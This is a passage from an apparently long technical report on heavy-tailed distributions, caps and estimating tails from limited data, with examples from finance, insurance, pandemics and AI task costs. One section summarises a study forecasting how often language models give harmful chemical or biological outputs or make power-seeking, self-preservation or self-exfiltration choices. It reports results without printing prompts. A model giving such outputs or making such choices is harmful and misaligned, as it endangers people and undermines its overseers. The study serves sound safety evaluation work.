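The constant $A$ can matter, though. For $\alpha = 1.5$ and a large cutoff, equating the two densities gives $A \approx 0.24$, while counting steps beyond the cutoff gives about 2.5. The centre of the distribution therefore reaches its crossover about ten times sooner than the counting rule implies, and the tails take longer. Any single crossover number is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

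Mantegna and Stanley tested this with simulations. In *Investigating the Structure of Truncated Levy-stable Laws*, Pakes reports that their sums approached a normal distribution more slowly as the cutoff rose, and that before then the density at zero fell for a long period at the rate of a stable law.

They also analyzed changes in the S&P 500 from 1984 to 1989, using 493,545 one-minute observations. As the interval grew from 1 to 1,000 minutes, the probability density at zero change fell with a slope of −0.712 on logarithmic axes. A normal process would have a slope of −0.5, and −0.712 corresponds to $\alpha \approx 1.40$. This scaling broke down at much longer intervals. Even at intervals under ten minutes, the extreme tails fell off roughly exponentially, faster than those of a stable distribution, so the variance was finite.

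This is decent evidence that finite variance and stable-looking sums can coexist in practice over three orders of magnitude. But price changes aren't independent, and the simplest version of the model doesn't reproduce the bursts of volatility in the data. Dependence alone might have produced the slow convergence. Mantegna and Stanley tested one model with dependence, GARCH(1,1), in which the current variance depends on recent changes and variances. It matched the distribution of one-minute changes, but its sums scaled with an exponent of 1.88, much closer to the normal value of 2 than to the observed 1.4. This is evidence against GARCH(1,1) as the explanation, but other forms of dependence might still account for the slow convergence.

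### Smooth cutoffs

Many quantities have no exact maximum but become much rarer beyond some size. Koponen proposed a version of the truncated Lévy flight for this case in 1995, in which the density at large $x$ falls as

$$\frac{e^{-\lambda |x|}}{|x|^{1+\alpha}}.$$

With the smooth cutoff, the tail is close to a power law for sizes well below $1/\lambda$ and exponential well above it, so $1/\lambda$ acts as the cap. The smooth cutoff has an explicit characteristic function (the Fourier transform of the density), which gives the moments directly, whereas the sharp cutoff had required simulations. Nakao notes in *Multi-scaling properties of truncated Lévy flights* that convergence to the normal distribution is slow under both.

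Matacz (1997), in *Financial Modeling and Option Theory with the Truncated Levy Process*, derives the crossover from the point where the standard deviation of the sum reaches $1/\lambda$. The result is again proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. He applies it to the Australian All Ordinaries share index, where half-hourly changes gave $\alpha \approx 1.2$ and the variance of daily changes gave a cutoff length of 80 index points. This put the crossover at about 222 half-hours, or 19 trading days. Earlier studies had found that the normal description becomes accurate after about a month.

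Even at the crossover, such sums are visibly non-normal. Their excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution, is $(2-\alpha)(3-\alpha)$ at that point, or 1.44 for the Australian index. This result comes from dividing Matacz's formula for the excess kurtosis by the one for the crossover. Beyond the crossover, the excess kurtosis falls in proportion to $1/n$.

The cutoff in this example is also quite uncertain. The data include the 1987 crash, a fall of 520 points. When Matacz fitted rises and falls separately, he obtained cutoff lengths of 41 and 122 points, and the longer one moved the crossover to about 30 days. A cutoff inferred this way summarizes past variance, so it offers much less assurance than a limit that someone enforces.

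Pakes points out that Koponen's formula above can't define a probability density if it holds for all $x$, because its integral near zero is infinite. Pakes fixes this for one-sided stable distributions by multiplying the density by a decreasing exponential, and then proves that the sum has three regimes, depending on a parameter proportional to $n\lambda^{\alpha}$. When the parameter is close to zero, the sum is close to stable. When it is moderate, the sum keeps the shape of a stable distribution with a smooth cutoff. The normal limit appears only once the square root of the parameter is large. Pakes doubts that anyone can say precisely where the regimes begin and end.

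Most of these results are for symmetric distributions, but harm and cost are one-sided, which makes convergence to a normal distribution slower. A one-sided sum has skewness that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, while a symmetric sum departs from normality mainly through its excess kurtosis, which shrinks as $1/n$. *Truncated Lévy Flights and Weak Ergodicity Breaking in the Hamiltonian Mean Field* (2012) describes the same pattern for one-sided truncated variables in a physical model, where sums stay close to a stable distribution until $n$ is far above a crossover value. However, it estimates that value using a symmetric approximation, which ignores the skewness.

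### Soft and hard truncation

If the cap is fixed and $n$ goes to infinity, the limiting distribution is always normal, so an ordinary limit theorem can't describe a cap that is too high to matter. In *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world*, Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010) avoid this problem by letting the cap $M_n$ rise with the sample size. They argue that this can be realistic when the cap and the amount of data both depend on the state of technology. One of their examples of a cap is the maximum file size in a common disk format, 4 gigabytes minus one byte.

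Their model moves a value above the cap down to the cap, or to the cap plus a light-tailed extra amount. Despite the word "truncation" in their terms, this is essentially censoring. They define two regimes for tail indices between 0 and 2:

- Truncation is soft if $nP(X > M_n) \to 0$. Sums then have the same stable limit, with the same scaling, as they would without a cap.
- Truncation is hard if $nP(X > M_n) \to \infty$. Sums then have a normal limit.

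The proof for soft truncation uses the same bound as the crossover number, because the two sums differ only if some case exceeds the cap. In the proof for hard truncation, the scale of the sum becomes much larger than the cap, so no single case can be large relative to that scale.

In between, $nP(X > M_n)$ tends to some positive number $\delta$, and the limiting distribution, which is neither stable nor normal, has two independent parts: a stable distribution with its large jumps removed, and a random number of jumps of exactly the size of the cap. That number has a Poisson distribution with mean $\delta$. An insurer near the crossover would therefore have some years with no loss at the cap, some with one and a few with several, and its yearly totals would cluster by the number of capped losses.

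When the cap is unknown, Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky propose a test of whether truncation is soft. The test requires an upper bound on the tail index. Its statistic raises every observation to a high power, then divides the sum of the results by the largest of them. This ratio stays small under soft truncation, because a few observations dominate the sum, but under hard truncation it grows without limit as the sample grows, because many observations lie near the cap.

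If the tail index is known to be below 2.1, for example, cubes are a suitable choice. In their simulations, a ratio above 8.2 then rejects soft truncation at the 5% level. A sample with 20 cases at the cap has a ratio of at least 20, so the test rejects soft truncation. A sample that passes may still come from a capped distribution but have too few cases near the cap for the test to detect it.

### A cap on each case and a cap on the total

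So far, the cap has applied to each case separately, as when a reinsurance contract limits the loss from a single event. A cap on the total, such as a monthly budget or an insurer's annual limit, works differently.

If 100 cases, each of size at least 1, have $\alpha = 1.5$ and no individual cap, but their total is capped at 1,000, the expected uncapped total is 300 and about one total in 185 reaches the cap. Below the cap, the distribution of totals is unchanged, including its skew and the dominance of single large cases. Adding more cases doesn't make the capped total normally distributed. With 1,000 cases, every total reaches the cap, so the capped total is always 1,000.

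The central limit theorem becomes useful again if one adds up many capped monthly totals. Each month's total is then one term in the sum, so the crossover number is measured in months. In the example it is about 185 months, or 15 years, even though those months contain 18,500 cases.

A cap on each case may not limit the total. If 100 cases are each capped at 10,000, the total can still reach a million, and if the number of cases is unlimited, so is the total. For example, capping the cost of each step an agent takes does little to limit the cost of a task with an unpredictable number of steps.

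Dependence between cases further weakens a cap on each case. If one fault does the same harm to 100 customers, a cap of $K$ on each customer's loss still allows a total loss of $100K$. Only independent faults count towards the crossover number.

### Do caps prevent a heavy tail from forming?

Every real quantity has some cap, so its variance is finite. *The common patterns of nature* (2009) notes that sums of a practical number of truncated power-law terms often still look like a power law or a stable distribution. It describes the tension between the finite variance of real quantities and the power laws that researchers keep observing, and considers the issue open.

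In the calculations above for 100 cases with $\alpha = 1.5$, a cap of 20 prevents the heavy tail, but a cap of 10,000 does not. The cap of 20 is close to the crossover, since 1.1 cases reach it on average. It lowers the expected total from 300 to about 255, and the level that one total in a hundred exceeds from about 760 to about 330. The normal approximation works reasonably well here, giving 323 for that level. The cap of 10,000 leaves the level of 760 essentially unchanged.

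A high cap cuts off the tail of the total only at around the cap's own size. With the cap of 10,000, the chance that the total of 100 cases exceeds its mean by 5,000 is about 1 in 3,500, the same as without a cap. The chance of an excess of 15,000 is about 1 in 18,000 without the cap but about 1 in 37 million with it, because no single case is large enough and two must combine. The normal approximation is useless for both excesses, since they are 25 and 76 standard deviations. *Effect of truncation on large deviations for heavy-tailed random vectors* (Chakrabarty, 2011) studies such extreme totals in general, again by comparing how fast the cap and the number of terms grow.

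Whether a sum counts as heavy-tailed in practice therefore depends on the sample size. In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) proposes a measure based on this idea. It ranges from 0 for the normal distribution to 1 for the heaviest tails with a finite mean. One of its purposes is to estimate how much data is needed to draw a conclusion when the distribution isn't normal.

The same cap can also affect a customer and a provider differently. Suppose that task costs are independent with $\alpha = 1.5$ and a cap of 10,000 times the minimum cost. A customer who runs 100 tasks a month would need about 830 years to reach the crossover number, so its monthly bills vary as if there were no cap. A provider that handles ten million such tasks a day reaches ten times the crossover number daily, so its daily totals are close to normally distributed.

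## How can a tail be estimated and forecast from limited data?

The calculations so far used a known tail index. In practice, analysts have to estimate it from past cases, and only the largest cases contain much information about it. A company with 250 recorded incidents may have only 25 that are useful for this. Standard methods work on samples this small, but their estimates can be too uncertain to show whether the variance, or even the mean, is finite.

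### Plotting the survival function

The usual first step is to plot the survival function with logarithmic scales on both axes. The $i$-th largest of the $n$ cases is plotted at height $i/n$. For a power law, $\ln P(X > x)$ is a constant minus $\alpha \ln x$, so the points fall near a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. An exponential tail curves downward, getting steeper as $x$ increases.

Such a plot helps to spot curvature, but it's a poor way to measure $\alpha$. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three plots looked roughly straight. They also fitted lines to 10,000 simulated values with a tail index of 1.5. A line through the histogram gave an index of 0.39 with bins of equal width, and 0.19 with bins that widened in proportion to the value. Either figure would imply an infinite mean for a distribution whose mean is 3,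 and the standard errors of 0.05 and 0.02 were far too small to reflect the errors in the estimates. A line through the survival function gave 1.487, which is much closer but still off by more than 40 times its reported standard error. Ordinary regression assumes that the points are independent, but each point on the survival plot also counts all the larger cases.

### The Hill estimator and the choice of threshold

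Most real data follow a power law only above some threshold $u$, if at all. Let $k$ be the number of cases above $u$, called exceedances, and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ their sizes. If the tail is exactly Pareto above $u$, then $\ln(X/u)$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$. The Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill proposed in 1975, is the reciprocal of the observed average:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln(x_i/u)}.$$

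This is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of $\alpha$ that makes the observed exceedances most probable. Its standard error is about $\hat\alpha/\sqrt{k}$. With 25 exceedances and an estimate of 1.5, the standard error is 0.3, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 225 exceedances. The estimator is too high on average by a factor of $k/(k-1)$, or about 4% with 25 exceedances. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 observations as a rule of thumb.

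An error of 0.3 in $\alpha$ changes the extrapolated probability of exceeding $100u$ about fourfold. The chance that a value above $u$ is also larger than $100u$ is $100^{-\alpha}$, which is 1 in 1,000 at $\alpha = 1.5$, but about 1 in 250 at 1.2 and 1 in 4,000 at 1.8.

A threshold that is too low biases the estimate by including cases that don't follow the power law, while one that is too high leaves few cases to estimate from. Analysts often plot $\hat\alpha$ against the threshold and choose a point where $\hat\alpha$ looks stable, or keep the largest tenth of the data. Clauset and colleagues prefer the threshold that minimises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. In their simulations this worked well with about 1,000 or more observations above the true threshold. With far fewer, such as 25, it is safer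 to report the estimate at several thresholds. The formula $\hat\alpha/\sqrt{k}$ also leaves out uncertainty about the threshold. To include it, one can resample the data with replacement many times, choosing the threshold and estimating $\alpha$ again for each new sample.

### The generalised Pareto fit

The Hill estimator assumes a pure power law from the threshold upwards. A more flexible method models the excess $W = X - u$ of each case above the threshold. By a theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, for a large class of distributions and a high enough threshold,

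$$P(W > w \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi w}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

which is the generalised Pareto distribution with scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is a power law with $\alpha = 1/\xi$. If $\xi$ is zero, the excesses are exponential, and if it is negative, they have a maximum. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, recommend this approach because it requires few assumptions about cases below the threshold.

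This flexibility makes the estimate less precise. In large samples, the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\xi$ has a standard error of about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, compared with $\xi/\sqrt{k}$ under the Hill method. For $\alpha = 1.5$ and 25 exceedances, $\xi$ is 0.67 and the standard error is 0.33. The 95% interval then runs from about 0, an exponential tail, to about 1.3, a power law with an infinite mean. So unless one assumes a power law, 25 exceedances are barely enough to establish that a tail is heavier than exponential.

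A positive estimate of $\xi$ doesn't prove that the tail is a power law. The limiting value of $\xi$ for a lognormal is zero, but the fitted value is usually well above zero at any threshold that real data can reach.

### Power law or lognormal?

The density of a lognormal is a parabola on logarithmic axes. Its slope changes by $\ln(100)/s^2$ over a hundredfold range of sizes, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of size. This change is about 2 for $s = 1.5$ but only about 0.5 for $s = 3$, so a wide lognormal is nearly straight over such a range.

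Even a narrower lognormal can be mistaken for a power law, because the second decade contains so little data. The lognormal in the earlier table of four tails has $s = 1.5$. The Hill estimator gives 1.54 on a large sample of its values above ten medians, close to the tail index of the Pareto in the running example. Out of 100 such exceedances, an average of 1.7 lie above 100 medians under the lognormal and 2.9 under the fitted power law. These averages are too close to tell apart from one sample. The probability of exceeding 1,000 medians is 25 times higher under the fitted power law than under the lognormal, but a sample of this size will almost never contain a case so large.

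Clauset and colleagues compare the two models with a likelihood-ratio test. The analyst fits a power-law density $f_P$ and a lognormal density $f_L$ to the same exceedances and computes

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{f_P(x_i)}{f_L(x_i)}.$$

A positive $R$ favours the power law and a negative $R$ the lognormal. But $R$ also fluctuates by chance, so the test divides it by $\sqrt{k}$ times the standard deviation of the individual terms and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. They treat a p-value below 0.1 as significant. Otherwise the data don't favour either model, which is useful to know before extrapolating. In their simulations, using the sign of $R$ alone misclassified too many moderate-sized samples. Counting only results with a p-value below 0.05 reduced the error rate to a few in a thousand.

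The test avoids false confidence, but it needs a lot of data to decide between the models. By a rough calculation, an analyst needs about 500 exceedances for an even chance of a significant result when the data are lognormal with $s = 1.5$ and the threshold is ten times the median. One case in 16 exceeds that threshold, so the analyst needs about 8,000 cases in all. An analyst with 25 exceedances should expect an undecided result and calculate the forecast under both models.

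### Why fitted models pass goodness-of-fit tests too easily

The likelihood ratio only compares two models, and both could be wrong. Analysts often check whether the power law is plausible by converting its Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance into a p-value with a standard formula. Clauset and colleagues warn that this formula is valid only if the distribution was fixed in advance.

Fitting the parameters moves the curve closer to the sample, including its random irregularities, so the distance is smaller than it would be for a curve chosen beforehand, and the p-value is too large. For a Pareto tail with a known threshold, the size of the effect can be worked out from published tables for the exponential distribution, because $\ln(X/u)$ is exponential. In a large sample, the standard formula gives a p-value of about 0.18 for a fit that should have 0.05, so an analyst who rejects models below 0.1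 would keep this one. If the threshold was also estimated from the same data, the formula overstates the p-value even more.

To correct for this, the analyst generates many data sets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each and measures each data set's distance from its own fit. The p-value is the share of these distances that exceed the distance for the real data. About 2,500 simulated data sets are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. The corrected test still has little power in small samples. With 100 observations from any of the three distributions in the plotting experiment, the average p-value was above 0.1, so the test typically failed to reject a power law even when the data were exponential.

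### Estimating a tail below a cap

If a cap truncates the data, removing every value above $T$, the survival plot bends downwards. The local tail index at $x$ becomes $\alpha/(1 - (x/T)^{\alpha})$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the index is 1.55 at a tenth of the cap and 2.3 at half the cap, and it grows without limit as $x$ approaches $T$. The bend looks much like that of a lognormal. Under censoring, the plot stays straight up to the cap and then drops vertically, because many cases sit exactly at the cap.

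Ignoring truncation makes the tail look too light. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and a cap at five times the threshold, the Hill estimator gives about 1.97 in a large sample. Inmaculada Aban, Mark Meerschaert and Anna Panorska published a correction in 2006, which *Extreme value statistics for truncated Pareto-type distributions* (2014) describes as an extension of Hill's estimator. Let $H_k$ be the average of $\ln(x_i/u)$ over the $k$ largest cases, with the next largest case as the threshold $u$, and let $r$ be the ratio of $u$ to the largest case. The estimate $\hat\alpha$ solves

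$$H_k = \frac{1}{\hat\alpha} + \frac{r^{\hat\alpha} \ln r}{1 - r^{\hat\alpha}}.$$

The second term, which is negative because $r$ is below 1, accounts for the large values that truncation removed. If the largest case is far above the threshold, this term is close to zero and the equation reduces to Hill's. The estimator uses the largest observation to estimate the cap, but if the actual cap is known, as with a token limit, it is better to use that. The correction is simpler for censored data. Each case at the cap contributes $\ln(K/u)$ to the sum in Hill's formula, but only the cases below the cap count towards $k$ in the numerator.

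Aban and colleagues also proposed a test for truncation, which *On the Truncated Pareto Distribution with applications* (2008) reproduces. If an uncapped Pareto with minimum $a$ fits $n$ cases, the approximate p-value is

$$p = \exp\left(-n\, a^{\alpha}\, x_{\max}^{-\alpha}\right).$$

The quantity in brackets, apart from its sign, is the number of cases that the uncapped Pareto predicts above the largest one observed. Suppose that 1,000 cases have a minimum of 1 and an index of 1.5, and the largest is 30. The model predicts about six cases above 30, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.2%. That is good evidence against an uncapped Pareto but doesn't establish a truncated one, since a lognormal would also produce fewer very large cases than the uncapped Pareto predicts.

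Fitting a truncated model to untruncated data needn't do much harm. *Fitting tails affected by truncation* (2016) reports that its estimators compare well with the best alternatives in most cases, even without truncation.

### The shadow mean

These corrections help little when the cap is far above every observed case, because the tail bends only beyond the range of the data. If the cap is known from other information, the mean must be finite, even if the tail looks uncapped and has an index below 1, which would imply an infinite mean without a cap. Taleb and Cirillo propose a way to calculate this finite mean.

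Let $Y$ be the bounded quantity, with minimum $L$ and known maximum $H$. They transform it into

$$Z = L - H \ln\left(\frac{H - Y}{H - L}\right).$$

When $Y$ is far below $H$, $Z$ is almost the same as $Y$, and as $Y$ approaches $H$, $Z$ goes to infinity. Since $Z$ has no upper limit, the generalised Pareto method applies to it. The analyst fits $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ to the values of $Z$ above a threshold $L^*$, then reverses the transformation. With $c = \alpha\sigma/H$, the mean of the cases above the threshold is

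$$E[Y \mid Y > L^*] = L^* + (H - L^*)\, e^{c}\, c^{\alpha}\, \Gamma(1 - \alpha, c),$$

where $\Gamma(\cdot,\cdot)$ is the upper incomplete gamma function. They call this the shadow mean because it isn't visible in the data. Combining it with the ordinary average of the cases below $L^*$, each weighted by its share of cases, gives an overall mean.

For a Pareto tail with minimum 1, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $H = 10{,}000$, the shadow mean is 25.0, compared with 21.2 under truncation and the earlier 27.5 under censoring. The three means differ only in how they treat cases near the cap. Taleb and Cirillo write that truncation gives a higher mean than their method, especially for $\alpha$ below 1, but here, with the same $\alpha$ in all the formulas, truncation gives a lower one.

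The choice among the three matters much less than the inputs. Raising the cap $H$ to 100 million raises the shadow mean to 179. With 25 exceedances, the Hill standard error at $\alpha = 0.8$ is 0.16. Under the original cap, lowering $\alpha$ by that much gives a mean of 66, and raising it by the same amount gives 11. The method therefore replaces an infinite mean with a finite one that is still very uncertain.

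Cirillo and Taleb applied it to pandemics in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), where $H$ is the world's population. They had earlier applied it to war casualties in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), where one of the shadow standard deviations was about three times the sample value.

### Why the observed mean usually falls short

As in the earlier budgeting example, most sample means at low $\alpha$ are too low because the record lacks the very largest cases. The missing share depends heavily on $\alpha$. For 100 Pareto cases with $\alpha = 1.5$, the largest case is typically about 28, and values above that contribute 19% of the true mean. At $\alpha = 1.1$, the largest case is typically about 92, and values above that contribute 64%. A typical record gives information about the size of this missing part only through the index fitted to the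 smaller cases.

A lognormal can behave the same way. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, plot one in which 85% of observations fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it, which corresponds to $s \approx 2$. They also calculate that with $\alpha \approx 1.13$, a sample mean needs about $10^{14}$ observations to match the gain in reliability that 30 observations provide for a normal distribution. As a conservative rule, they treat any variable with $\alpha$ of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice, and Cirillo repeats the rule in his section of the survey *Forecasting* (2020). The rule applies to forecasts of the mean, and other features of the same variable can be much easier to forecast.

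### Exceedance probabilities and quantiles

One such feature is the exceedance probability $p$, the chance that a case is larger than a given size. Its natural estimate is the share of the $n$ past cases above that size, which has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ however heavy the tail is. If 10 cases in 100 exceed a million dollars, the estimate is 10% with a standard error of 3 percentage points, and both figures would be the same if the largest case were ten times as big. Quantiles inside the range of the data are also fairly stable. With 100 independent Pareto cases, the 90th percentile has a relative standard error of about 20% at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 27% at $\alpha = 1.1$, where the sample mean is close to useless.

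Beyond the largest observation, both targets require extrapolation. If $k$ of $n$ cases exceed the threshold, the fitted tail gives

$$P(X > x) \approx \frac{k}{n}\left(\frac{x}{u}\right)^{-\hat\alpha}.$$

Suppose 25 of 250 cases exceed $u$. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, one case in 10,000 exceeds $100u$. That level rises to $316u$ if $\alpha$ is one standard error lower, at 1.2, and falls to $46u$ if it is one standard error higher, at 1.8. The forecast varies by a factor of about seven across this range, but it stays finite, and a forecaster can state the range.

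Quantiles are safer targets, but they don't measure the losses beyond them. Two risks can have the same 99th percentile and very different average losses above it. For this reason, Taleb and colleagues consider exceedance probabilities essentially useless for risk management. A probability can't exceed 1, but the loss may have no practical limit, so a small error in the probability can mean a large error in money. They prefer expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a chosen quantile. For a Pareto with $\alpha > 1$, this is $\alpha/(\alpha - 1)$ times the quantile, or six times at $\alpha = 1.2$. At $\alpha = 1$ or below, it is infinite. Insurers care about this average, but it is as hard to estimate as the mean.

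They also criticise forecasting tournaments, where participants assign probabilities to yes-or-no questions, and call the resulting "superforecasters" a masquerade. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a reply defending the tournaments, treats skill at estimating probabilities and awareness of systemic risk as compatible aims.

The criticism is much weaker when the loss is capped. The mean of a loss censored at $K$ is the integral of the survival function up to $K$, so exceedance probabilities at enough sizes up to $K$ determine it. An insurer that pays at most ten million dollars per claim needs good probabilities only for losses up to that amount.

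### The argument over COVID-19 forecasts

In June 2020, the International Institute of Forecasters hosted a dispute over whether point forecasts make sense for heavy-tailed variables (*Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis*). Both sides distrusted the pandemic forecasts, but for different reasons.

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, compared forecasts with actual outcomes. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. Ioannidis and his colleagues attributed the forecasting failures to poor data, wrong assumptions, errors and groupthink, among other causes, and thought better data and validation could fix some of these problems.

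Taleb and colleagues replied that forecasters and their critics were both wrong to focus on point forecasts. If pandemic deaths have a tail index below 1, as Cirillo and Taleb estimated from 72 past pandemics, there is no finite mean to forecast. A point forecast could then be right only by luck, and an error would reveal little. Forecasts can also change people's behaviour, so their later accuracy is a poor test of them. They argued that policy should rest on the properties of the tail, and that risks that can multiply by contagion call for early precautions even when data are poor.

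Ioannidis and colleagues called the attack on point forecasts a strawman, since serious modellers summarise skewed distributions with a full predictive distribution. They also questioned whether the Pareto model fitted better than alternatives such as a gamma distribution for the logarithm of deaths. They argued that planning for extremes is difficult in practice because there is no single worst case, so a planner has to decide whether to prepare for an event with a chance of 0.1%, 0.001% or far less, and at what cost. They added that precautions can have extreme consequences too, citing an estimate that prolonged lockdowns might cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2025.

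Each side is partly right about point forecasts. The strawman charge is fair when applied to careful modellers, but the Georgia example is a single number, so point forecasts did circulate. A range isn't automatically better. Ioannidis and colleagues also list as a failure a prediction of between 3,100 and 65,000 British deaths from swine flu, when 457 people died. A predictive distribution helps only if its tail is about right, which is hard to check with limited data.

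Ioannidis and colleagues also saw a severe selection bias in the sample of 72 pandemics, because the worst outbreaks are more likely to be recorded, and thousands of unrecorded ones may have killed more than 1,000 people each. Taleb and colleagues replied that extreme value methods deliberately use only the extremes, that they were studying only pandemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that random subsets of 30 pandemics gave similar tail indices.

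The first part of this answer covers only outbreaks missing from below the threshold, which don't affect the estimate. Outbreaks missing from just above the threshold can bias it. For example, if the chance that an event of size $x$ enters the record grows as $x^{0.3}$, a true tail index of 1.1 appears as 0.8, and a finite mean appears infinite. Random subsets can't reveal this error because they all come from the same incomplete record.

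### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Forecasts of rare AI failures also have to be made from few extreme cases. A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from such small tests to larger numbers of queries.

The method first replaces a yes-or-no outcome with a continuous one, the query's elicitation probability $p$, which is the chance that the query produces a harmful answer. Because a model's answers vary at random, $p$ may be above zero even for a query that the model nearly always refuses. A test of a thousand queries in which nothing goes wrong therefore still yields a thousand values of $p$, and the largest of them indicate what a bigger set of queries might contain.

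The method converts each $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises without limit as $p$ approaches 1. It assumes that the logarithm of the survival function of $\psi$ is a straight line in the upper tail,

$$\ln P(\psi > x) \approx a x + b, \qquad a < 0,$$

which amounts to a generalised Pareto tail with $\xi = 0$. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, the line implies that $-\ln Q(n)$ falls as a power of $n$. Suppose, for illustration, that $Q(100)$ is $10^{-8}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-6}$. The exponent shrinks by a quarter for each tenfold increase in queries, so $Q(100{,}000)$ is about $10^{-3.4}$, or 1 in 2,400.

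The main experiment generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured the probability that each query would elicit a specific harmful output. The tests used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The baseline was a normal distribution fitted to all the scores in the test.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, baseline |
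|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, harmful instructions | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that induce a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 is a factor of 50. The last row comes from multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration, asked with varying system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

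The tail method was better throughout this table, and it underestimated the highest elicitation probability in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the baseline. This supports fitting the tail separately from the bulk, although the two methods differ in both the data they use and the shape they assume. The tail method's forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method is therefore usually informative but occasionally fails badly, which is unsurprising because it fits a line to only ten points.

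The results may not fully carry over to real deployments. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the tests, whereas real use can be millions of times larger. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same distribution, but real users change their behaviour and attackers adapt to the model. Most of the harmful-instruction experiments measured the probability of one fixed output, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

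The method forecasts how often a behaviour occurs, not how severe the resulting harm is. Two harmful answers count equally, even if one user ignores the instructions and another follows them. In the earlier approximation $E[N]\,P(X > x)$ for an extreme yearly total, the method could help to estimate $E[N]$, the expected number of incidents, but estimating $P(X > x)$ still requires data or assumptions about the damage each incident does.

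## Why might a few AI tasks cost far more than the rest?

Extrapolating a fitted tail beyond the data is easier to justify if we know why the tail has that shape. At least three mechanisms can give task costs a heavy tail even when the underlying quantities are thin-tailed: runs that stop at different rates, agents that start again after every failure, and conversations that the model reprocesses in full at every turn. The mathematics is fairly simple, but the assumptions are hard to check, especially for retries.

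### Runs that stop at different rates

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it has some probability of producing the token that ends its answer. If this probability were the same $p$ at every step of every run, the length $L$ of an answer would exceed $n$ tokens with probability $(1-p)^n$. That probability falls exponentially as $n$ grows, so lengths would have a thin tail.

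*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) derives a power law by letting $p$ differ between runs. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a one-line reply in one run and a detailed explanation in another. If each run has its own constant rate $p$, with density $f(p)$ across runs, then

$$P(L > n) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^n f(p)\,dp.$$

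For large $n$, the factor $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-np}$, which is negligible unless $p$ is around $1/n$ or smaller. Only the density near zero matters. If $f(p)$ behaves as $c\,p^{\alpha-1}$ there, substituting $u = np$ gives

$$P(L > n) \approx c\,n^{-\alpha}\int_0^\infty u^{\alpha-1}e^{-u}\,du = c\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. This is Theorem 3.2 of the paper. As an extreme example, if $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then $P(L > n)$ is exactly $1/(n+1)$. The tail index is 1 and the mean length is infinite, even though a run with any given $p$ has a finite expected length of $1/p$.

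Runs with low stopping rates make up a growing share of the runs still going, so the longer a run has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. With $\alpha = 1.5$, a run that has reached 10,000 tokens has a 35% chance of reaching 20,000, and a run that has reached 100,000 has the same chance of reaching 200,000.

The weak point is the assumption that each run keeps the same stopping rate throughout. In the paper's main example, the data format JSON, a model has almost no chance of stopping between an opening brace and the closing one, but the rate goes back up once the brace closes. The theorem requires runs that stay unlikely to stop for as long as they last, which might be true of a model stuck repeating itself.

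The theorem also requires rates arbitrarily close to zero. If no run has a rate below 1 in 100,000, the power law can hold up to roughly 100,000 tokens, but beyond that the tail is exponential. The paper reports that a log-t distribution, whose logarithm follows Student's t-distribution, fits measured lengths well. That fit isn't evidence for the theorem, because the log-t has a heavier tail than any power law.

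### Starting again after every failure

An agent that fails at a task can start over from scratch until it succeeds. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over*, Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues (2007) analysed computing jobs like this, such as a file transfer that discards the partial file after every error. They proved that the total time is heavy-tailed whenever task lengths have no upper limit, even if the lengths and the times to failure are both thin-tailed.

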